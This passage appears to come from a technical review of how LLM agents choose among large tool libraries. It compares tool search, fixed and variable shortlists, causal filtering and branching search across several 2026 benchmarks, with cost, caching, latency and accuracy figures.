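The tasks could matter just as much. Anthropic's evaluations may have included many tools with similar names, which the company identifies in its post as a common cause of errors. If the tools in MCP Atlas are easier to tell apart, hiding most of them would help less. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without its tasks.

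Another difference is that Anthropic's design shows the model nothing from the tool library by default before a search, while OpenAI's shows a short list. A visible list makes the model less likely to overlook a tool, but the model can still confuse tools with similar names. This explanation is weaker if the list in OpenAI's test covered only the 36 servers and not their individual tools.

Accuracy can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. Tool search may help on some tasks where the model would have picked a similar but wrong tool, and cause failures on others because the search misses the right one. These misses can outweigh the gains, as in Microsoft's test, where accuracy with search stayed slightly below accuracy with the full library.

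Finally, 250 tasks are too few to rule out a modest difference in accuracy between the two runs. GPT-5.4 scored 67.2 percent on MCP Atlas overall. If it scored about the same here and the two runs were independent, the standard error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both runs used the same tasks. OpenAI claims in its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, that tool search improves tool selection in real deployments, but gives no figures. Tool selection could improve without raising the task score, since a model that picks a wrong tool can often recover and still finish the task.

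### Results on newer models

Neither company has published a comparable test of its latest models, but *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) reports a November test of three recent open models. Rai built a simulated company with 42 tools on 12 servers, for jobs such as billing, chat and log analysis, and fixed the analysis plan before running the final test. Each model attempted the same 119 tasks twice, once with all 42 tools and once with only those selected by a router, a small model that predicts which tools a task needs. The router selected 2.6 tools on average and missed a needed one in 3 of the 119 tasks.

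| Model | Success, all tools (%) | Success, subset (%) | Tokens per task, all | Tokens per task, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 82.4 | 26,602 | 15,099 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 86.6 | 16,779 | 10,439 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 56.3 | 74,608 | 35,547 |

The weakest model completed 24 more tasks with the subset, while the other two did not improve. Qwen completed four fewer, too small a difference to show that selection harmed it. The tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, because Rai generated them from 21 templates.

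Nemotron's gain may come more from freed context space than from better tool choice. In earlier runs with all the tools, it failed several tasks because long logs overflowed its context. Removing 39 tool definitions from every request leaves more room for logs.

The router removed about 94 percent of the tools but only 38 to 52 percent of the tokens, close to OpenAI's 47 percent. Most of the remaining tokens come from the conversation and the tool results. To reduce those, Rai let the models search for tools and then write a script that calls them, so that only the script's final output returned to the context. With this method, Qwen completed 99.2 percent of the tasks using 4,362 tokens per task. The improvement comes from searching and scripting together, so it doesn't measure the effect of tool selection alone.

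GitHub also reports better results on two coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after reducing Copilot's built-in tools from 40 to 13. At the same time, it introduced new ways to group and choose the other tools, so the improvement may not come from the smaller default set.

### What 20 calls cost

In the earlier example, a task takes 20 model calls and Anthropic's five servers supply 55,000 tokens of definitions. With tool search, Anthropic reports about 500 tokens for the search tool and 3,000 for the definitions it loads, or 3,500 in total. GPT-5.4 launched at $2.50 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached ones. If the first call is billed at full price and the other 19 read from the cache, the definitions cost 2.9 times as much as processing them once (1 + 19 × 0.1). This ignores any surcharge for writing to the cache and assumes that the 3,500 tokens are there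 from the first call.

| Arrangement | Equivalent full-price tokens | Cost of definitions | Context they take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All definitions, no cache | 1,100,000 | $2.75 | 55,000 |
| All definitions, cached | 159,500 | $0.40 | 55,000 |
| Search, no cache | 70,000 | $0.18 | 3,500 |
| Search, cached | 10,150 | $0.03 | 3,500 |

Tool search saves nearly $2.60 per task without a cache and 37 cents with one. The search adds a call, which processes the rest of the prompt again. If the rest of the prompt is 20,000 cached tokens, the extra call costs half a cent plus the price of the query's few tokens.

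The saving in context is 51,500 tokens in both cases, about a quarter of a 200,000-token window. For larger libraries, saving context matters more than saving money. Saha and colleagues put PayPal's full set of definitions at 140,200 tokens, or 70.1 percent of such a window, and caching them would still leave the agent only about 30 percent for everything else. When Rai increased the library to 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fit in Qwen's context and the agent failed all ten test tasks. It completed nine of them when it searched for tools and wrote scripts instead.

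For a short task with a small library, searching can use more tokens than it saves. *Skill Blocks* (2026) gives a formula for agent skills, and the same arithmetic applies to tool definitions. Compared with a single call that includes everything, loading on demand saves about

*U* − (*r* − 1)*B* − *rT*

tokens. Here *U* is the length of the definitions that the model never loads, *B* the rest of the prompt, *r* the number of calls including the search, and *T* the length of the search tool's own definition. With 52,000 unused tokens, a prompt of 10,000, two calls and a 500-token search tool, the saving is 41,000 tokens. With ten tools of 150 tokens each, of which the task needs two, only 1,200 tokens go unused, and searching costs 9,800 more tokens than it saves.

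### When a cache cancels the saving

OpenAI's 47 percent reduction in tokens does not necessarily cut costs by the same percentage, although The Next Web (2026) wrote that it "translates directly into lower costs". Tool search removes the tokens that caching makes cheapest, and it barely affects output tokens, which cost six times as much as uncached input on GPT-5.4.

Tian and Guan replayed 600 requests with the provider's cache working normally, once with the full tool library and once with ten tools chosen for each request.

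| Measure, per request | Full library | Ten tools |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 87,074 | 2,196 |
| Share of input read from the cache (%) | 98.9 | 14.4 |
| Input cost | $0.00075 | $0.00082 |
| Seconds | 3.76 | 2.33 |

The shortlist reduced input tokens by 97.5 percent but did not lower the cost. The full library is the same for every request, so nearly all of it came from the cache. The shortlist changed with each request, so most of it was billed at full price. When Tian and Guan suppressed the cache, the shortlist cut the input cost by the same 97.5 percent.

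This result also depends on an unusually low price for cached tokens. Judging from the bills, cached tokens cost less than 1 percent of the normal price. If the same shares of input were cached, the shortlist and the full library would cost the same at a cached price of about 1 percent. At the 2.5 percent that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, the shortlist would be about 40 percent cheaper, before any charge for writing to the cache. At 10 percent, it would cost about a fifth as much as the full library. An agent that loads definitions at the end of one long conversation keeps its cache, so it avoids the problem of a shortlist that changes with every request.

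### The time that searching adds

Ordinary retrieval takes very little time. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that searches over 121 tools took under 91 milliseconds and included the right tool in the top three results 97.1 percent of the time. But its reported token reduction of 99.6 percent is surprisingly high. Three of 121 tools are 2.5 percent of the library, so the selected definitions would have to be about a sixth of the average length to save that many tokens.

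Selecting tools with a language model adds a delay. Rai's router took about 1.6 seconds to judge 30 candidates, while a larger general-purpose model took 0.75 to 0.9 seconds. For two of the three agents, the shorter prompts offset the router's delay, so the median task took about as long as with all the tools. For the third, Gemma, the median time rose from 5.7 to 7.0 seconds.

Tool search requires at least one extra call to the agent's main model. Stacklok measured averages of 12.1 and 13.6 seconds for the two versions of Anthropic's tool search, compared with 5.8 seconds for its own product. But it ran its own search locally and Anthropic's over the network, so the test doesn't show which method is inherently faster.

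Later calls can make up for this time because the model has less to read. Tian and Guan report that even a greeting took over 5 seconds to answer in their own deployments with more than 200 skills and tools loaded. In their replay, the shortlist saved 1.4 seconds per call with normal caching and 6.9 seconds without a cache. If an extra search call takes 2.3 seconds, as a call with the shortlist did, an agent with a working cache recovers that time after two calls. Over 20 calls it would finish about 26 seconds sooner, but a user who asks a single question would wait about a second longer.

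## How many tools should be shown, and when does filtering backfire?

No single number of tools suits every agent. The top five results of a good retriever can be enough for a request that needs one tool, but even 50 can be far too few for a task that needs a chain of tools. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026), agents that were given the 50 best matches from a library of 1,897 tools at the start of each task solved none of the 75 tasks in one benchmark. Filtering backfires when it leaves out needed tools more often than it prevents wrong choices. This is most likely with a weak retriever, a task that needs several tools, or a model that already does well with the full library.

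### Two chances multiplied

For a request that needs one tool, the chance of success with a shortlist of *k* tools is

success(*k*) = *R*(*k*) × *A*(*k*)

Here *R* is the chance that the shortlist includes the needed tool, and *A* is the chance that the model then chooses it. A longer list raises *R* but usually lowers *A*. With these invented figures, ten tools work better than either 3 or 50:

| Tools shown | Needed tool shown, *R* (%) | Chosen when shown, *A* (%) | Success (%) |
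|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 97 | 68 |
| 10 | 90 | 92 | 83 |
| 50 | 97 | 75 | 73 |

Going from 3 tools to 10 multiplies *R* by 1.29 and *A* by 0.95, so success rises. Going from 10 to 50 multiplies *R* by only 1.08 and *A* by 0.82, so success falls. A longer list raises success as long as *R* grows by a larger factor than *A* shrinks. If a task needs several tools, *R* becomes the chance that the list includes all of them. That chance is lower, which favors longer lists.

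With the full library, *R* is 1, so a shortlist improves accuracy only if *R*(*k*) × *A*(*k*) is greater than the model's accuracy with the full library. If a model picks the right tool from the full library 95 percent of the time, a shortlist that includes that tool 90 percent of the time will lower its accuracy, even if the model always picks the right tool when it is on the shortlist.

This may be what happened in one of Kher and colleagues' tests. Their retriever helped GPT-5.4 on their main benchmark, but on a set of banking tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full library than with any version of the retriever, by at least 3.4 and 2.1 points respectively. The other two models did better with the best version of the retriever than with the full library.

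Current models can still lose accuracy when a list has many misleading tools. GPT-6 Luna solved 76 percent of Mazhar and colleagues' tasks when it had only the tools each task needed, but 48 percent after they added about 40 faulty or misleading variants of those tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 100 to 96 percent, and GLM-5.3 Flash from 100 to 92 percent.

A model with a long list of tools may also call none of them. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* that the share of requests with no call rose from 8 to 19 percent as they showed a model more of Alibaba Cloud's tools. Their gateway instead searches more than 3,000 tools, and its top 15 results have a recall of 98 percent, so it rarely leaves out a needed tool. But a shortlist of 15 would still take up about 21,000 tokens of context, given that 120 definitions came to over 166,000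 tokens, or about 1,400 each, for two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Bits-over-Random

A shortlist of 100 tools from a library of 500 has a one-in-five chance of including the needed tool even if the software picks at random. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, called Bits-over-Random (BoR):

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist includes a suitable tool, and P_rand is the share that a random shortlist of the same length would achieve. If *m* of the *N* tools in the library are suitable, then

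P_rand = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one needed tool, this is simply *k*/*N*.

With a library of 500 tools and a perfect retriever, a shortlist of 3 scores log₂(500/3), or about 7.4 bits, and a shortlist of 100 scores log₂(500/100), or about 2.3 bits. Each additional bit means the retriever does twice as well compared with chance. Doubling the list lowers the score by one bit unless the longer list finds more of the needed tools. Once a retriever succeeds more than half the time, its success rate can't double again, so each further doubling of the list must lower the score.

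BoR scores only the shortlist, so if an agent sees the whole library, P_obs and P_rand are both 1 and the score is zero, no matter how well the model chooses. Repantis and colleagues apply the formula to Anthropic's 58 tools and assume that four of them suit each task. A perfect shortlist scores about 1.7 bits with 5 tools, 0.28 with 20 and zero with all 58. They call the region near zero the "collapse zone" and connect it to the wrong tool choices that Anthropic reports.

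The calculation can't establish that connection because it doesn't model how an LLM chooses. The score in this example also falls quickly because several tools suit the task, but having several suitable tools makes the model's choice easier if any one of them will do. Their experimental evidence comes from documents, not tools. When they gave an LLM 100 retrieved documents instead of 10, its accuracy on a classification task fell from 66 to 50 percent with one retriever and from 68 to 58 percent with another. Each test had only 50 questions, so these drops amount to eight and five answers.

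### Shortlists that vary in length

A fixed *k* gives an easy request more tools than it needs and a hard one too few. In a second paper, Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to choose *k* for each request. It goes down the retriever's ranking one tool at a time, using the scores so far to decide whether to stop. If the right tool is on the list when it stops, it receives a reward of −log₂(*k*/*N*), which is larger for shorter lists. If the tool is missing, it receives no reward. Each extra step also carries a small penalty.

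The table shows how often the list included the right tool. For the last two rows, the researchers prepared a smaller set of candidates for each request.

| Benchmark and retriever | Variable list, found (%) | Average length | Fixed list, found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 370 tools, BM25 | 90.3 | 7.4 | 90.8 with 50 tools |
| BFCL, 370 tools, embeddings | 85.0 | 1.4 | 97.5 with 5 tools |
| ToolBench, 50 candidates, embeddings | 61.9 | 4.4 | 64.7 with 5 tools |
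| MetaTool, 100 candidates, BM25 | 96.2 | 80.7 | 83.7 with 50 tools |

In the first row, a list of about seven tools includes the right one nearly as often as a list of 50. The second row suggests that the choice of retriever matters more than varying the list's length. A fixed list of five tools chosen with embeddings included the right one more often than either list in the first row, while the trained program stopped too early.

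Varying the number of tools shown can't make up for a retriever with uninformative scores. In the last row, BM25 ranked the right tool first for only a third of requests, and its scores gave little indication of where to stop, so the program showed about 81 of the 100 candidates.

On ToolBench, the fixed list of five had better overall coverage, although the variable list helped with the hardest requests. The variable list found the right tool for about 13 of the 76 requests (16.7 percent) where the retriever ranked it between 6th and 20th, too low for a list of five to include. But the variable list sometimes ended too soon, and it missed the right tool for about 30 of the 116 requests where that tool ranked between 2nd and 5th, all of which the fixed list covered. A fixed list of 20 had even better overall coverage, at 77.3 percent.

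The program's success doesn't always depend on the BoR reward. In the first row's setting, a simpler reward that also favored short lists reached 88.9 percent with 6.4 tools. On ToolBench, though, with a simpler reward, the program stopped after 1.5 tools on average and found the right one only 47.6 percent of the time.

*MagicSelector* sets the length without this kind of training, by cutting the ranking where the relevance scores drop sharply and where neighboring tools stop resembling each other. It argues that a fixed minimum score fails when a request contains several tasks, since a tool for one task may match the whole request poorly. In the earlier lunch example, a minimum similarity of 0.5 would keep `create_event`, at 0.55, but drop `send_message`, at 0.44, which is also needed. The largest drop in the scores comes after the fifth tool, from 0.37 to 0.12, so a cut there would keep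 both needed tools and remove only the weather forecast.

### Choosing from a shorter list

To see whether shorter lists also help a model choose, Repantis and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the shortlists for 120 BFCL requests and made it pick exactly one tool for each. They retrained the program for this test, and its lists averaged 2.2 tools instead of 7.4. The BoR scores in the last column are calculated from their other figures.

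| Shortlist | Right tool shown (%) | Chosen when shown (%) | Overall success (%) | BoR (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 65.0 | 100 | 65.0 | 7.9 |
| Variable, 2.2 on average | 76.9 | 93.1 | 71.7 | 7.0 |
| Five tools | 84.2 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 6.0 |

The often-quoted comparison of 93.1 with 87.1 percent counts only the requests for which the right tool was on the list. Across all requests, Claude chose correctly almost equally often with the two lists, 88 times with the fixed one and 86 times with the variable one.

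Part of the six-point gap also comes from which requests each figure covers. The variable lists left out the right tool for more of the harder requests, and Claude's 93.1 percent excludes those requests. If both figures covered the same mix of easy and harder requests, Claude would score about 92 percent with the variable lists. A shorter list still seems to help Claude choose, but the gain is closer to five points than six.

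BoR ranks the lists in the opposite order from overall success. A developer who picked the list with the highest BoR would show one tool, and the model would fail 8 percentage points more often than with five. BoR can show that a long list is little better than a random selection, but a developer still needs to test the model to choose *k*.

The test doesn't cover lists of more than five tools. On this benchmark, the top 50 tools included the right one 90.8 percent of the time. A list of 50 would beat a list of five only if Claude chose correctly more than 81 percent of the time when the right tool was on the list (73.3/90.8).

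### When a keyword shortlist does worse than the full library

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) compared six ways of choosing tools on 102 calendar, email and file tasks. The library had 100 invented tools, and four models attempted every task with every method.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Success | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 24,569 |
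| Top 5 by keywords | 5 | 0.61 | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Top 10 by keywords | 10 | 0.72 | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool that could run | 5.7 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on a path to the goal | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool on the path | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2,405 |

The keyword shortlists saved about 80 percent of the tokens but lowered success by 11 to 22 points. They also led to more wrong calls than the full library, because the models had to choose one of the visible tools and so made a wrong call whenever the right tool was missing.

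The last row is the researchers' own method, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering. It ignores how well a tool's text matches the request and uses a short contract for each tool, which lists the information that the tool requires (its preconditions) and the information that it produces (its effects). For the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM", it works like this:

1. The filter starts with what the agent knows: the date, a description of the event and the new time. The goal is `event_updated`.
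2. It checks which tools can run. `update_event` can't, because it requires an `event_id`. `search_events` can, and it produces an `event_id`.
3. It tries sequences of tools, shortest first, until one reaches the goal. Here that sequence is `search_events`, then `update_event`.
4. It shows the model only `search_events`. After the model calls it, the agent knows the `event_id`, and the filter shows only `update_event`.

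If *s* is the set of things the agent knows, a tool with preconditions *P* and effects *E* can run when *P* ⊆ *s*, and running it changes *s* to *s* ∪ *E*. The task is complete when *s* includes the goal. The filter never shows `create_event` and `delete_event`, though they are also about calendars, because neither is on the shortest path.

Hiding only the tools that can't run yet isn't enough. That rule hides `update_event` until the agent has an `event_id`, but it still shows every tool that could run and wouldn't help. It scored 0.65, well below the full library.

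### What the 0.99 measures

The score of 0.99 reflects the filter's inputs more than how well models choose from short lists. Babu and Iyer gave the filter each task's goal in symbolic form, along with hand-written contracts for all 100 tools. With that information, an ordinary search algorithm can work out the whole plan. The model then sees a single tool with an instruction to call it, and the simulated tool returns a fixed result, so the model has almost no chance to choose wrongly.

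A real request doesn't come with a symbolic goal. Someone has to write the contracts or have software infer them, and the agent has to keep track of what it knows. If a contract lists a precondition the tool doesn't need, the filter may hide the right tool. If the filter finds no path, it shows no tools, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Babu and Iyer suggest a real system could then ask the user a question or fall back on ordinary retrieval. They also suggest adding a few recovery tools when a call fails or the agent is unsure of its state.

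The gain in success also came from only two of the four models. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 0.48 to 0.94, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro Preview from 0.83 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite had already scored 1.00 with all 100 tools visible, even though the full list has a BoR of zero. A keyword shortlist could therefore only lower their success or leave it unchanged. Causal filtering still cut Sonnet 4's tokens from 24,858 to 1,819 per task and removed its few wrong calls.

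A follow-up, *ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), tested seven models with several kinds of distractor, including near-duplicates and tools that a task needs only later. Success averaged 32.1 percent with all tools and 85.7 percent with causal filtering. The much lower score for the full library suggests that these distractors were harder to ignore. However, the filter again had correct contracts. The benchmark is designed to include tests with missing and false preconditions and effects, but Babu and Iyer have not yet reported those results, which would show how quickly the advantage disappears when contracts are imperfect.

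### Judging tools by their results

A shortlist can backfire even with a small library. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with 15 tools, seven useful and eight distractors. It has ten types of task, each of which needs a chain of tools. The researchers used several methods to pick a fixed set of tools for each type, and the table shows accuracy for three of the eight models.

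| Model | All 15 tools (%) | BM25 (%) | Embeddings (%) | LOTS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 | 19.3 | 20.5 | 82.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.7 | 39.3 | 11.1 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.7 | 37.5 | 38.8 | 91.4 |

Selecting tools by their descriptions lowered these models' scores by 40 to 69 points. A sequence of tool calls fails if any required tool is missing, and the description of a tool that handles an intermediate result may have little in common with the wording of the request.

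The last column is the researchers' method, Likelihood-Only Tool Scoring (LOTS), which judges tools by their results. The agent first handles some requests and gives its answers. The method then keeps each answer fixed, removes one tool's output from the record, and measures how much less likely the model finds the same answer:

contribution = *L*(answer | full record) − *L*(answer | record without the tool's output)

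*L* is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. If *L* is −0.2 with a calculator's output and −0.9 without it, the calculator contributed 0.7. The method averages these contributions over all requests of one type and keeps the highest-scoring tools. Later requests of that type get the same set, so the agent doesn't have to search again.

The scoring doesn't require knowing whether the answers were correct, though Zhang and colleagues did use correct answers to decide how many tools to keep. One weakness is that a tool that supports a wrong answer scores just as well as one that supports a right answer. Zhang and colleagues report that correct and incorrect answers often produce similar tool rankings.

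Filtering seems to help more as the library grows. As the library went from 30 to 240 tools, Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy fell to 34.5 percent with every tool visible, but never dropped below 53.8 percent with only the selected set visible.

Text matching can help or hurt, depending on whether requests name what they need. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-4B solved 17.7 percent with all tools shown, 25.6 percent with a set chosen by embeddings and 28.1 percent with LOTS. On tasks with working tools, such as reading text from an image and calculating with it, Qwen3.5 9B solved 40.2 percent with all tools shown, 14.3 percent with tools chosen by BM25 and 45.5 percent with LOTS.

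LOTS suits an agent that repeatedly gets the same kinds of request. It can't score a tool until the agent has had access to it, and it needs token probabilities from the model. If those probabilities aren't available, a developer might reuse a set of tools chosen with another model. On BFCL, showing a model only the tools selected using another model's rankings beat showing it every tool in 18 of 20 pairings. All of the tested models are small and open, and in the results above, larger models often had less to gain.

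### When the library outgrows the search

A larger library can hurt an agent even when its shortlist stays short, because more tools are candidates for the same few places. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, call this the "Tool Overload Phenomenon". They gave three models science problems and libraries of 100, 250 or 500 functions. They searched the libraries using either the whole problem or each sub-question separately. The table shows accuracy averaged over chemistry, mathematics, physics and materials science.

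| Model | Query | No tools (%) | 100 tools (%) | 250 tools (%) | 500 tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Whole problem | 52.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| | Sub-questions | 52.8 | 61.6 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o | Whole problem | 40.4 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 50.9 |
| | Sub-questions | 40.4 | 59.0 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Whole problem | 22.9 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| | Sub-questions | 22.9 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 33.3 |

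Accuracy was lower with 500 functions than with 100 in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, subject and query type. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's physics score rose from 60.0 to 64.2 percent when the whole problem was used as the query. The clearest failure was Qwen2.5 7B on materials science, also with the whole problem as the query. It scored 35.8 percent with 100 functions but 24.0 percent with 500, which was lower than the 30.1 percent it scored with no tools.

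Lu and colleagues suggest that similar functions may push the right one out of the results, or that the results may include it among others that confuse the model. In the terms used above, either *R* or *A* could fall. The paper doesn't report how often the search found the right function, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Each search by sub-question returned three functions whatever the size of the library, so a longer list isn't the cause in those searches.

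Splitting a problem into steps and searching for functions for each step raised average accuracy for every model and library size, by 0.3 to 6.9 points. To find the molar mass of a gas, for example, the system searches separately for functions that convert the density, convert the pressure, calculate the molar volume and calculate the molar mass. All three models are old, so these results are better evidence about searching than about how current models handle similar tools.

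Translating company-specific terms in a query can also improve tool search. Li and colleagues used software to extract rules for rewriting queries with knowledge of Alibaba Cloud's services. These rules raised the accuracy of their tool recommendations from 80.8 to 99.7 percent.

### Searching again and trying tools out

If one search can't find every needed tool, an agent can search again as the task progresses. Mazhar and colleagues tested this on PlanBench-XL, a set of simulated retail tasks that require at least five tool calls. In one task, the agent must find out when a refund was completed, given only a shipment number and a customer's name. It has to go from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, an internal review, the refund and the refund's completion time. Few of these steps appear in the request, so a single search at the start is unlikely to find all the tools.

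The table shows the percentage of 75 tasks solved. MCP-Zero lets the agent search for tools whenever it lacks a capability. BRIA, the researchers' own method, also lets the agent try several tools before it decides which results to use. In both methods, each search returns up to 50 tools.

| Tools shown | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed tools | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
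| Top 50, one search | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top 250, one search | 8.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Top 500, one search | 18.7 | 30.7 | 22.7 |
| MCP-Zero | 18.7 | 37.3 | 32.0 |
| BRIA | 22.7 | 37.3 | 38.7 |

Two of the models solved every task when given only the right tools, so most failures in the other rows come from the search. For a single search, longer lists worked much better, even at 500 tools. A developer would conclude the opposite from the BFCL requests, where five tools were enough.

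BRIA with GPT-6 Luna found a complete chain of tools for only 83 of the benchmark's 327 tasks. When it did, it gave the right answer 81.9 percent of the time. When the top 500 tools from a single search included a complete chain, the answer was right 53.3 percent of the time. The researchers credit BRIA's higher rate to fewer irrelevant tools, which is plausible, but the two methods also work differently and may have found complete chains for different tasks.

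When the agent repeats a query, BRIA leaves out the tools it has already returned and gives the next best ones, so that repeating a failed query doesn't return the same useless results. GPT-6 Luna solved 17 of the 75 tasks with this rule and 12 without it.

BRIA also lets the agent try several tools before adopting one. If more than one tool or data source might meet a need, the agent opens a separate branch for each. Each branch can search and call tools but has no access to the others. The agent then compares the results and copies only the useful branches into its context, so failed attempts don't fill it up.

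For example, in one task the agent must find the title and price of a video game someone bought on a certain date, without being told where the record is. BRIA opened one branch for a movie database, which had no relevant records, and another for a store database, which had the answer. MCP-Zero found a purchase record that didn't name the game, then stopped searching.

The benefit of branching depends on the task. On the MCP Atlas benchmark, copying every branch into the context without comparing the branches lowered scores by 2 to 7 points. On PlanBench-XL, doing this made no difference for two models, and GPT-6 Luna solved one more task. The gains there probably come mainly from better searches.

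Branches can only call tools that don't change anything. For example, an agent can query two databases to see which one has a record, but it can't send a message with two different tools and then keep the better result.
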